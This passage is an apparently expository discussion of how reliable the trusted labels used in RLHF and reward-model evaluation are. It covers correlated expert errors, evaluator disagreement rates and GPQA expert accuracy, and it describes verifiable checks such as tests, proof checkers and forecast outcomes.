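None of these methods checks the trusted labels. If the expert shares the misconception of the 70, three labels on disputed items again give odds of 729 to 1, but in favour of the false answer. Screening with gold questions would then remove the informed evaluators, and the correction in prediction-powered inference would be zero.

The figure of 729 also depends on treating the expert's three errors as independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the expert is mistaken about the belief behind all three items, whichever answer is right, and would then be wrong on 90% of them. The odds fall to

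(0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.729) ≈ 8.9 to 1

More labels from the same expert cannot raise the odds above 9 to 1. Three more labels from a second expert, whose chance of being mistaken is independent of the first's, raise them to about 79 to 1. Consulting several experts with different training is therefore better than asking one expert many questions when a misconception is suspected.

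A 10% risk may be optimistic. Freedman and colleagues note that evaluators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three RLHF projects, one of them InstructGPT. Researchers also often disagreed with one another. In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, two researchers gave the same answer about 73% of the time, no more often than two InstructGPT contractors did. Some of these disagreements are about taste, so these rates don't show how often researchers were wrong about facts.

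Expert reliability is easier to measure on questions with an answer key. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues asked specialists to write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists who had or were pursuing doctorates in the same field answered about 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite web access and more than half an hour on each question. Expertise helped a lot, but a single specialist would still be a poor source of trusted labels on questions this hard.

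Giving people better tools does not remove the problem. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed research that seemed to show that simple procedures help people check models more capable than themselves. The evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

Some developers use models as the trusted source. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared an Anthropic preference dataset with the scores of a committee of "gold" reward models, and found little or no agreement on more than a quarter of it. They used the results to clean the data, and models trained on the cleaned version performed better. But reward models learn mostly from people's preferences, so such a committee can share a widespread human error, and a pair that it and the evaluators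 both get wrong would pass as reliable.

### Checks that do not rest on opinion

Some trusted labels come from events in the world instead of someone's judgement. A program either passes a test or fails it, proof-checking software accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows, and the outcome of a forecast eventually becomes known. These checks cannot share a popular belief, although each has limits of its own:

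- Running code shows only how it behaves on the tests. The programs in the study by Wen and colleagues passed the simple tests that people wrote and were still wrong.
- Proof checkers verify that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what the original question asked.
- Outcomes can arrive too late to guide training, and a good forecast can fail by chance.

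Measurements have error rates as well, as the COVID-19 tests do, but developers can often estimate these separately.

Checks of this kind can show whether a reward model has learned what is correct or what people like. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena and a separate set of 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all marked for correctness against a verifiable standard. A reward model that favoured persuasive falsehoods could do well on the human preferences but would lose accuracy on the marked answers.

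Developers can also use checkable items to test the trusted evaluators themselves. A doctor who gives trusted labels on medical summaries could first predict the results of completed trials that she has not read about. Accurate predictions would be evidence of her general competence, but they would not show whether she is right about a particular treatment that most doctors misjudge. To test that, the developer needs a checkable question about the same belief. Where none exists, the best available evidence is agreement between experts whose errors would have different causes.
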